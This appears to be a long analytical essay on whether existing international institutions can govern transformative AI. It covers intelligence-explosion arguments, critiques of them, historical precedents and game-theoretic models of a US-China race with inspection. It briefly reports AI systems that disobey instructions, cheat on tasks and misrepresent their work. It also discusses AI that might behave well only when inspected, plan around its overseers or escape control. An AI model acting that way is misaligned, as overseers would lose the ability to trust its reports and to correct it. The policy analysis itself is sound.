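# Are International Institutions Adequate for Transformative AI, and Does It Call for New Global Forums?

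## Transformative AI, international institutions and the four claims at issue

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or more. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build systems that could have such an effect, and people disagree about whether existing international treaties, agencies and summits could handle them. Some say the challenge is unprecedented and call for new international forums and norms. Others say that it resembles dangers states have handled before, that existing bodies can adapt, or that new bodies would fail for the same reasons as the old ones. Much of the dispute arises because people use the same words in different senses.

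### Transformative AI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, compared it with the agricultural and industrial revolutions and gave a more detailed test. AI would probably qualify if it could do, unaided, all the work of the scientists behind a technology that drives a transition of that size. It would also probably qualify if it could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or over half of the world's wages. It would also qualify if an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, became the main driver of the transition.

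The definition is about effects, so a system could be transformative while lacking many human abilities. It also sets a high bar. Consultants speak of AI "transforming" business and compare it to electricity, but *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that such effects fall far short of an industrial revolution. Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it.

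Superintelligence, by contrast, is defined by ability. It means AI far more capable than the best humans at almost all intellectual work. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a higher bar, requiring a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years and the technology of 2010 to work on a single problem. A program that is superhuman only at the board game Go does not count. The distinction matters for governance because an institution that watched only for superintelligence could overlook a much narrower system that upended politics through surveillance.

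An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research, so that each gain brings the next one sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as years of advances compressed into months or less. AI systems that can do research enlarge the research workforce, which then produces better systems that enlarge it again. Several things slow this loop, including diminishing returns (the easy discoveries go first), limits on data and on compute (the computing power used to train or run AI), tasks that resist automation, and steps that take time, such as training runs lasting months. Economists summarize part of this balance with a number, *r*, which measures the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if *r* is below 1, keeps a steady pace if *r* is 1, and accelerates if *r*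 is above 1, as long as nothing else limits it.

"The singularity" is an older name for the most extreme form. Strictly, as Genewein and colleagues explain, it refers to hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing. For example, if capability *A* grows according to d*A*/d*t* = *cA*², it reaches infinity at the finite time 1/(*cA*₀), where *A*₀ is its starting level. No physical process does this, because frictions bend the curve into an S long before then. But people use the word loosely for any very rapid take-off. "Intelligence explosion" also has a looser use. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) applies it to a social process already under way, in which people collaborate with AI agents and agents collaborate with one another. An acceleration of AI research is also distinct from its possible consequence for technology at large,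 which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes as a "century in a decade".

As of December 2026, AI does much of the work of developing AI, but it has not brought about a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Chan and colleagues report that AI writes most of the code inside the companies that build it, and that the best systems complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days. They add that the share of research and development work AI did with no more than broad human oversight at the US developer Anthropic rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. These systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it. In November a mathematician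 working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The community around the proof-checking language Lean confirmed the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). In December OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question about the shapes of spaces. Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

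### What international institutions do

An international institution is a lasting set of rules that several states share, or a shared body that makes or applies such rules. The term covers both the World Health Organization, which has a staff and headquarters, and the G20, a club of large economies with no permanent secretariat.

Some institutions share knowledge. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses research to give governments common facts to argue from, without telling them what to do. Others set norms, or shared expectations about conduct. The Codex Alimentarius Commission writes standards for food production and labelling that regulators widely recognise, though nobody can enforce them. The World Trade Organization makes binding rules for its members. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance by sending inspectors to see whether states are diverting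 nuclear material to weapons. The United Nations Security Council has the strongest enforcement powers and can impose sanctions or authorise force. Gavi, a public-private vaccine partnership, distributes benefits by helping poorer countries immunise children.

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) drew up a similar list of functions for AI and added the control of inputs, such as the specialised chips that supply compute. They left open whether new or existing organisations should perform these functions. Several bodies may share a single function, and one body may perform more than one, as the IAEA does in both promoting and policing civilian nuclear technology.

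Institutions also differ in what their members have promised. A treaty legally binds states. Soft law consists of written commitments without legal force, such as the declaration on the human genome and human rights that UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, adopted in 1997. A forum is a standing or repeated meeting where states and others deliberate, with or without the power to decide. It may produce a treaty, soft law or neither. Climate policy combines a treaty with a forum. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change is a framework convention, a type of treaty that sets aims and procedures first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. The yearly conference of its parties is a forum.

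States can agree on soft law faster than on a treaty, and they can fall back on it when treaty talks stall. The literature review *International AI Institutions* reports that critics doubt non-binding agreements have much force once they become inconvenient.

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no single body in charge. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses climate as an example, where the framework convention exists alongside the scientific panel, funds for poorer countries, development banks, the G20, networks of cities and coalitions of private firms. A regime complex lets different groups of states handle different parts of a problem, and it can grow without waiting for one comprehensive treaty. It also leaves gaps and duplication, and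 a government that dislikes one body's rules can turn to another body. Many parts of a regime complex for AI already exist, including the UN's bodies on AI.

### Four claims, not one

The case for new international arrangements usually bundles four claims.

1. *Novelty*: transformative AI poses a challenge that is new in kind.
2. *Inadequacy*: existing international institutions cannot meet it.
3. *Incompleteness*: any response will leave gaps.
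4. *New forums*: the world needs new forums, and new norms with them.

It is tempting to read these as a chain in which each link pulls the next. They are logically separate.

Whether a problem is new does not determine whether it needs a new institution. Much of international law sets broad duties without mentioning any technology, and governments and lawyers stretched existing rules to cover submarines and later cyberattacks, with mixed success. Many international lawyers say that human rights law, the laws of war and the doctrine of state responsibility already apply to AI. An old problem, however, may need a new institution. Atrocities are as old as war, but states did not adopt the treaty that created a permanent international court to try individuals for them until 1998.

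The claim that existing institutions are inadequate can mean two things. It can mean that they lack the necessary mandates today, which is true but not very interesting, since no existing inspectorate has a mandate to examine the world's AI data centres. It can also mean that they could do too little even after their members had amended their mandates and budgets, which is harder to judge. Even if that is true, the case for new forums also depends on whether a new body would do better. If rivalry makes the United States and China unwilling to open their data centres to an existing agency, they would also refuse a new agency with the same members, unless its design changed their reasons for refusing.

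Hardly any agreement is complete, in the sense of providing for every situation that may arise. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does not mention orbital debris, but it still established what states could expect from one another in a field that was then new. An incomplete response can be good enough if its gaps fall where mistakes are small or reversible. Incompleteness therefore supports pessimism only when combined with an account of where the gaps would be and what harm they would allow. It may even count in favour of a standing forum, where states could settle what an agreement left open, though the forum's own agreements would also be incomplete.

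People combine the claims in different ways. Those who would adapt existing bodies accept that present arrangements fall short but deny that the world needs new bodies. Others would regulate AI at home and count on the effects spreading abroad, as those of European rules often do. *International AI Institutions* treats this as a distinct strategy that gives no priority to international bodies. Many reformers want a new organisation on an old model, typically an "IAEA for AI", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the challenge is wholly unlike earlier ones. A smaller group thinks that no past institution is a good enough model, and this group relies most on the claim that the challenge is new.

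### Five tests of adequacy

Whether an institution is adequate depends on what it is supposed to do and how fast the technology moves. Answering five questions makes the judgement more definite.

*Speed* concerns whether the institution can act and revise its rules in time. Ho and colleagues expected rapid progress to make it difficult for any international standard-setter to keep up. The speed needed depends on the scenario. A treaty that takes four years to negotiate might be adequate if AI advances steadily over decades, but would come too late if years of progress happened within a few months. For that faster scenario, Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in, which would make quick negotiation less necessary.

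*Coverage* is whether an arrangement reaches the states and firms that matter. The Carnegie Endowment notes that a handful of countries develop most of the advanced systems and chips, so an arrangement with few members could cover much of the development. But private companies build the systems, and an agreement between governments reaches a company only through the government with power over it. One leading developer outside the arrangement might be enough to defeat it.

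*Knowledge* is an institution's ability to learn what is being built. Companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation of AI research could occur without anyone outside the company noticing. Knowledge includes verification, which means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep it, but even a body with no agreement to verify has to know roughly what AI can do.

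*Enforcement* is an institution's ability to penalize a breach. Loss of market access or chip supplies might suffice without military force, and for some governments so might public exposure. The expected penalty must exceed what a state or firm would gain by cheating, and with transformative AI that gain might be very large.

*Legitimacy* is whether those affected accept an institution. Transformative AI would affect nearly everyone, including billions of people in countries that build none of it. A pact between the two leading powers could therefore have good coverage but little legitimacy.

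The tests conflict with each other. A forum open to every state has a better claim to speak for those affected, but it tends to be slow and to settle for weak terms that every member will accept. A club of like-minded states moves faster but leaves out rivals whose cooperation may be indispensable. A single institution does not have to pass every test. A scientific panel, for example, can do its job without punishing anyone. The institutions in a regime complex need to pass the tests collectively, and they fail any test that each of them leaves to the others.

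### What could count as evidence

Nobody has yet governed transformative AI, so all the evidence about how to do it is indirect. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

Conceptual argument can show whether a conclusion follows from its premises and which premise the parties actually disagree about, but not how likely the premises are. Formal models can also show, for instance, when two rivals would both keep a bargain to slow down, though real governments may not resemble the players in the model. Engineering studies bear mostly on knowledge. They can establish that an inspector could detect a large training run, but not whether any state would let the inspector in.

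Historical cases show how governments have acted under real pressure. But there are few of them, and the conclusions depend heavily on which case is chosen. Someone who starts from nuclear inspections will tend to reach a different view from someone who starts from the internet. Studying the bodies now dealing with AI avoids the need for analogy, but those bodies are young, and success with today's AI may not carry over to AI that is much more powerful or arrives much faster.

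Surveys and citizens' assemblies are the most direct evidence on legitimacy, but people's views of an imaginary institution may change once a real one imposes burdens on them. Crisis exercises put officials or experts through an invented emergency and can expose confusion about who decides what, but participants don't face the stakes that would shape their behaviour in a real crisis. Detailed proposals show whether someone can specify a new institution precisely enough for others to find its faults. *International AI Institutions* counts forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies, which is good evidence of demand among the people who write proposals but much weaker evidence that states would join.

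## Conceptual arguments: is the challenge new in kind?

The claim that transformative AI poses a new kind of challenge rests mostly on conceptual arguments, because there is no transformative AI yet to observe. The most developed argument is about pace. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century of technical progress in less than a decade, while the people who must respond still think, meet and vote at their present speed. Other arguments concern the technology itself, especially the possibility that an AI system might act against the people trying to govern it.

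### A century in a decade

The argument is about research effort, the total amount of thinking that goes into science and technology. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI's contribution starts small but grows much faster, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how fast by multiplying two trends. The first trend is growth in what they call effective training compute, which rises about tenfold a year through bigger training runs and better algorithms. They assume that a gain of this size lets developers run about ten times as many AI workers of a given ability on the same chips. The second is growth in the stock of chips for running models, which is about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives a 25-fold increase in AI researchers each year, a growth rate about 600 times the human one.

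While AI does little of the world's research, its growth hardly affects total research effort. Once AI does as much research as people do, the total grows at AI's pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought in 2025 that AI would probably reach that point within two decades. They estimated that research effort would then grow fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over a decade, even on the cautious assumptions that power shortages have stopped training runs from growing and that AI does not improve its own software in a self-sustaining loop.

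Ten million times the effort would not bring ten million times the progress. Returns to research diminish, and researchers duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard model from growth economics that includes both effects:

*g* = *αS*⁰·⁷⁵ / *A*²·⁴

Here *g* is the growth rate of technology, *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology already reached and *α* is a constant. Because of the exponent on *S*, doubling the number of researchers speeds progress by only about 68%. Because *A* is in the denominator, each advance makes the next one harder. When research effort grows at 4% a year, technology settles into growth of 1.25% a year, which MacAskill and Moorhouse take as the normal pace. To make progress ten times as fast, effort has to jump about 21.5-fold at once (21.5 to the power 0.75 is 10) and then grow by 40% a year to offset the rising difficulty.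 Over a decade, that is roughly a 600-fold increase. The cautious scenario far exceeds this, and in the model it yields more than three hundred years of progress. The argument therefore does not depend on an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a self-sustaining software loop has only about an even chance of speeding progress up.

The model's weak point is that it counts only thinking. Drug trials take time however clever their designers are, and somebody has to build the laboratories. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a more pessimistic version, in which extra researchers help less and less because the remaining work has to happen in sequence. Ten million times the effort then makes progress about thirteen times as fast, and they concede that the case is no longer clear once ideas also get harder to find. They expect abundant thinking to get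 far more out of each experiment, but their main reply is that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance very quickly even if particle physics made no progress. However, a century of progress concentrated in mathematics and software would leave governments with less to cope with than a century of new weapons, drugs and machines.

### Human decisions at the old speed

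MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a pace by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. In this compressed history, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The thirteen days of the Cuban Missile Crisis shrink to 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who talked his submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo, has less than an hour to do so. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote afterwards that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

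If everything sped up equally, including thinking, the same history would happen sooner. The difficulty comes from the parts that do not speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which the century keeps its full length but everybody is awake for 1 hour and 40 minutes a day instead of 16 hours and 40 minutes. Institutions add further delays. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and the key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

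The Cuban example overstates how much faster research would shorten a crisis, because the length of a crisis depends partly on how fast leaders choose to move. Faster research would not by itself have made Khrushchev write his letters sooner. It would more reliably shorten the gap between crises, so that governments faced the next one before they had dealt with the last. AI might also speed up human decisions and negotiations a little. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect good AI advisers to help, and they imagine AI negotiators that could share their governments' secrets, settle a deal, and then forget everything except its terms.

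MacAskill and Moorhouse think some hard problems can be left to later, better AI, such as governing nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late. The argument is that superintelligence can solve these problems if it does what people want, and that they hardly matter if it doesn't. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this argument for problems that arrive before superintelligence can help. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control the superintelligence that came later.

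They also reject it where the chance to act closes early. States are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and early terms can last for decades. The Outer Space Treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. Treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not shorten that by much. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will lead. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, but the winner of a race would have no reason to share afterwards (a commitment problem). These are reasons to start early on any international arrangement that will be needed, whether new or adapted from an existing one.

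### Would the growth last?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) disputes the growth assumptions behind one of the strongest claims about AI, that self-improving machines will keep accelerating until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, but asks why the acceleration should then continue. Many things grow explosively only for a while. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

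Thorstad thinks a claim of sustained explosive growth needs unusually strong evidence because it starts out improbable, and several things count against it. Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, took an eighteen-fold rise in research effort between 1971 and 2014. A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and energy, capital and the size of atoms also set limits. Intelligence also seems to grow far more slowly than the hardware that supports it. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly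 linear gains in performance.

Thorstad then takes apart the two best-known philosophical arguments on the other side. David Chalmers held that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, and pointed to how much more Alan Turing could design than an average person. That is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still there to make. Nick Bostrom's argument is more formal:

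rate of intelligence change = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain requires. If effort rises in line with intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Under that assumption, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom based this on the claim that hardware had improved steadily under roughly constant effort, but Thorstad's figures for Moore's law show that the effort was far from constant.

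This is a good case against the singularity, but it applies less to the compressed century than it might appear. MacAskill and Moorhouse build diminishing returns into their model, and their baseline requires only more AI workers of the same ability, so it does not matter much that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. They also partly answer Thorstad's challenge to produce a measure of performance that grows exponentially. The length of the machine-learning tasks that leading models could complete was doubling about every seven months, though task length may not measure intelligence.

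The objection about bottlenecks is the one that carries over. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole process can go at most ten times faster. For research, that limit is a century's worth of progress in a decade. If a fifth of the work cannot be sped up, the limit is a century's worth in twenty years, which would still be extraordinary but would give treaty negotiators twice as long. The dispute then depends on how much of the research process cannot be sped up, which nobody has measured for science as a whole.

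### AI research in 2026

AI research is the best place to look for early signs, because it works mostly with code and computation. Google DeepMind has given two rather different accounts of its own research. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components were becoming automated while humans remained involved. On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the lab, gave recursive self-improvement much of the credit for its recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

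The two statements may not conflict. "Recursive self-improvement" here means that AI helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the loop runs on its own, as Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. AI could help a great deal with some steps while the remaining steps kept the whole process from moving much faster. Google also released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but a company can release models more often without learning more per month. Incentives may also matter. A finding of rapid acceleration would have been alarming in a safety report, and a lab chief talking to the press has reason to sound impressive. The October document was at least meant to assess the whole process, so it deserves more weight on overall speed, though it cannot settle what happened in the weeks that followed.

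Anthropic's figures, with AI doing 26% of research and development largely unsupervised by August, point to a faster-moving trend. But that share doesn't measure how much faster research and development is going. If AI did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be higher, because AI also assists with the other 74% and allows experiments nobody would otherwise have bothered to run. It could be lower if people spend much of the saved time checking the results.

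On this evidence, AI can already do a good deal of research work, as the compressed-century argument requires. There is little sign yet of a sharp rise in the overall rate of progress, but the argument places that rise after AI's research effort has matched humanity's, so a flat rate today is weak evidence against it. MacAskill and Moorhouse worried that a run of modest advances might never prompt anyone to declare an emergency, and suggested that governments agree beforehand on a tripwire for declaring one, such as AI having automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers.

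### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think that focusing on the speed of AI research misses the point. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* became the main alternative to the view that superintelligence is imminent, and they restated their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound, so by "normal" they do not mean mundane or predictable. They argue that a long causal chain separates a new capability from its effect on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, which leaves many points at which to intervene.

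Narayanan's World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the chain with four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. A company turns it into a product, such as a code editor. Individuals start making simple applications with it. Finally, people and organisations rearrange what they do around it. Each stage has its own speed limits, and the last can be very slow when it requires collective action. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the drawbacks. Better AI would not remove such obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise deny that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because they think the limits on building and deploying powerful systems lie largely outside the systems' technical design.

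In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption of AI does not protect against attackers, who can use it without reorganising an institution such as a hospital. They rely instead on resilience, which means strengthening society's defences whatever the source of an attack. Defenders have coped with superhuman tools before. For years, automated programs have found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders came to rely on them more than attackers did. To defend against biological weapons, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. Keeping the capability itself out of dangerous hands would be harder than nuclear non-proliferation, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and rivals can match the leading systems within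 months. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that a government that tried would need ever-wider powers over what people may build and publish.

Opponents dispute nearly every step. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits apply to its progress, and that people can keep AI safe through outside controls alone, without aligning its aims with their own. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, grants that effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* argues that "normal" is an odd word for what Narayanan seems to expect, which is AI that can substitute for people in much of human endeavour within a few decades.

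Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively that AI will spread slowly through offices, hospitals and courts. Their account fits less well with what might happen inside an AI company, which can use a new system in its own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. If the danger is that such a system escapes its operators' control, or that someone steals it, most of the limits on how fast AI spreads take effect too late. They would answer that controlling AI does not look particularly hard. Their main disagreement with their critics is about how hard control is, which has little to do with diffusion.

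Kapoor and Narayanan's position is also awkward for anyone who hopes to govern AI on an old model. If AI is harder to contain than uranium, then in at least one respect it is worse than the nuclear danger, for which states built their most intrusive inspectorate. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that states should put their effort into resilience instead, but someone less confident in resilience could conclude from the same premise that existing institutions are inadequate.

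### Which earlier dangers had these features?

Apart from speed, the argument that AI poses a new kind of challenge rests on four features of the technology. Each has some precedent, so the argument depends on how much those precedents leave unexplained.

**AI might resist control.** *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of a race between the United States and China. It treats two of them, being overtaken and stumbling into war, as familiar from earlier arms races, and the third, losing control to agents far more intelligent than people, as new. Pandemics are the closest natural parallel. A virus spreads on its own and can evolve to evade vaccines, but it cannot anticipate them. Banks do anticipate their regulators and look for loopholes, but courts can fine or jail the people in them. Nuclear weapons do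 nothing by themselves, and even the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating the launch decision, had no aims of its own.

The remaining difference is that an AI system could plan around the people governing it and has no obvious reason to fear a penalty. An inspector would have to ask whether such a system was behaving well only because it was being inspected, a question that doesn't arise with missiles. This difference depends on people building systems with both the ability and the inclination to resist control, and today's AI shows only fragments of either.

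**Private firms make the key decisions.** In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) argues that companies make most of the important decisions about frontier AI, including what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. International law is difficult to apply to them. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN member states committed themselves to making their digital laws comply with international law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

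Governments have some power over AI firms. US export controls have limited who can buy advanced chips, and a government can shut a firm out of its market. But governments do not always use the powers they have. In January 2025 the Biden administration imposed controls on exporting the trained parameters of some leading models, and the next administration declined to enforce the rule. In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense clashed over the company's request that the military not use its Claude model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. Chesterman concludes that states and firms hold different kinds of power and may have little incentive to use them towards a common end.

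The best precedent is finance. A few banks took risks that their supervisors did not understand, across borders that the supervisors could not easily cross, and by 2008 whole economies depended on their survival. Unlike banks, AI companies may come to hold capabilities as militarily important as an arsenal. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, were built and owned by states from the start. But private military power also has a precedent in the English East India Company, which had its own army and ruled much of India before the British government took over. The combination is therefore unusual and a serious problem for institutions whose members are all states, but it is hard to call it new in kind.

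**A lead might be decisive and permanent.** The first state to obtain superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals, either by finding their hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a missile defence that nothing could get through. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because rivals could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. A few surviving warheads can inflict terrible damage, so an attacker must find nearly all of them at once, while the defender can add decoys or build more warheads. The leading state would also have to procure and build any missile shield it designed, possibly while a rival's spies watched.

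Fearon's argument weakens the case for a decisive lead, but states that wrongly feared a disarming strike might still be quick to fire in a crisis, as Rendall and colleagues warn, and AI makes the balance of power hard to judge because nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes. The American nuclear monopoly lasted from 1945 to 1949 without giving the United States control of the world. If technology moved ten times as fast, a lead of under five months would be equivalent to those four years. Irreversibility has precedents too, since nobody can restore a melted ice sheet on a timescale that matters to politics. The remaining candidate for a new kind of challenge is that a political outcome might become irreversible, with one government or company in charge for good. How likely that is depends heavily on how fast AI improves.

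**One technology affects every field.** MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to raise questions about bioweapons, drone swarms, propaganda, property in outer space and the rights of digital minds, perhaps all within a few years. International bodies are mostly organized by subject, so none has a mandate covering all of these questions. This breadth has precedents, though. Electricity also entered every field, and climate change affects farming, energy, trade and migration.

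The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, whose *Architectures of Global AI Governance* Chesterman reviewed, finds this breadth partly reassuring. AI mostly speeds up or changes activities that existing jurisdictions already cover, whereas space travel and the early internet opened up territory with hardly any law. Lawmakers will have to amend rules that require a ship to have a crew, but they need not reinvent maritime law. Chesterman largely agrees, and thinks that enforcing existing human rights and product liability law would deal with much of the harm from biased or unsafe AI. The exceptions he names are the lack of red lines against AI that nobody can control or contain, and the need to be able to trace an AI system's actions to a person, company or state. Both concern AI as an actor, so the legal survey's conclusion is close to that of Rendall and colleagues.

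### New in kind, or larger and faster?

A rough way to tell whether a problem is new in kind or only in degree is to imagine the same developments spread over a century. If governments would then know how to handle the problem, even if they often handle it badly, its novelty lay in size or speed. The problem of a century's change compressed into a much shorter period disappears. A decisive lead becomes much less likely, because rivals have decades to copy it. Private power and the breadth of AI's effects remain problems, but finance and electricity posed them before. A system that could plan around its overseers would still be unfamiliar if it developed slowly, so if anything about transformative AI is new in kind, it is this ability.

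The case for new forums does not depend on AI posing a new kind of challenge. Existing bodies can take on problems their founders did not foresee. The World Health Organization began work on AIDS in the 1980s, and the UN moved coordination to a new programme, UNAIDS, in the 1990s because of dissatisfaction with how the various agencies were working together. Loss of control to AI might call for new norms and unfamiliar expertise, but the need for a new forum depends on whether an existing one could acquire them.

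The more modest claim, that the challenge is larger and faster than earlier ones, gives the argument for new forums more support. If technology advanced at ten times the normal pace, a treaty that took four years to negotiate would come into force after forty years' worth of technical change. Chesterman observes that major changes to global institutions have needed a crisis, as when the Second World War led to the United Nations. States would still take about as long to build an institution after a crisis, and the next crisis could come before they finished. That is a strong reason to have a forum ready beforehand. But existing bodies already have members, staff and budgets, which gives them a head start. The case for new forums therefore rests on the more modest claim and a further one, that governments could make a new forum act quickly when they could not do the same with an old one.

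## Models and engineering: could rivals agree and check compliance?

A forum that meets quickly can still achieve nothing if its most powerful members would gain by breaking its decisions. Formal models can show when two rivals would keep an agreement to slow AI development. In these models, much depends on how likely each side is to detect cheating by the other. Engineering studies help judge whether inspectors could make detection likely enough.

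### A race that neither side wants

Suppose two states each choose either to pace their AI development, going no faster than agreed, or to race. The table gives invented scores for each outcome, where higher is better.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| **A races** | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

A scores higher by racing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B paces and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B faces the same choice. Both therefore race and score 2, although each would score 3 if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to pace doesn't help, because each side would still gain by breaking the promise.

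Inspection can change the result. Suppose A secretly breaks the agreement and B detects the breach with probability *p*. If B notices, it races too, and A scores 2. If B doesn't notice, A scores 4. On average, cheating gives A

2*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 2*p*

Keeping the agreement gives A a payoff of 3, so it is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 4 − 2*p*, that is, when *p* is at least 50%.

A score of 4 seems low for a secret lead that might bring superintelligence. If an undetected breach is worth 10, cheating gives 2*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 8*p*, and pacing holds only if *p* is at least 7/8, or 87.5%. If such a breach is worth 100, *p* must be at least about 99%. Even very good inspectors might not deter a state that expected so much from winning.

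Tougher penalties lower the detection rate needed to deter cheating. If other states would also cut off a cheating state's access to chips and trade, so that it scored 0 instead of 2, a prize of 10 would require a detection rate of only 70%. But B's response hurts A only if B can still catch up, so a breach that B discovers after A has gained a decisive lead counts as undetected. An intelligence explosion could leave inspectors very little time to detect a breach.

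### When trust would be enough

The scores change if racing alone is less attractive, perhaps because a state that hurries might lose control of its own AI. Suppose both states score 4 if they both pace and 2 if they both race. A state that races alone scores 3, and one that paces alone scores 1. Neither state now gains by racing while the other paces, but each still does worst if it paces alone.

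If A thinks B will pace with probability *q*, pacing gives A an average of 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*. Racing gives 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*. A does at least as well by pacing if *q* is 50% or more. The two stable outcomes are that both pace or both race, in each case because each expects the other to do the same.

Game theorists call this an assurance game or "stag hunt". *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) suggests that it "would seem easily resolved by communication", at least between two states with no other problem to solve. But even here, a state that intends to race scores higher if its rival paces (3 instead of 2), so it has a reason to promise restraint whatever it plans to do.

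A also may not know B's scores. They might be those of the prisoner's dilemma, in which case B will race unless inspection deters it. If A thinks this is more than 50% likely and has no way to check, A should race, even though it would most like both sides to pace. Inspectors would then be useful mainly for reassurance. They would only have to convince A that B is probably pacing, not deter a rival that would prefer to cheat.

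### Which game are the United States and China playing?

The two games differ mainly in whether a state would rather race while its rival holds back or have both hold back. That preference depends on how much the state expects to gain from a lead and how much it fears losing control of AI, and people disagree about both.

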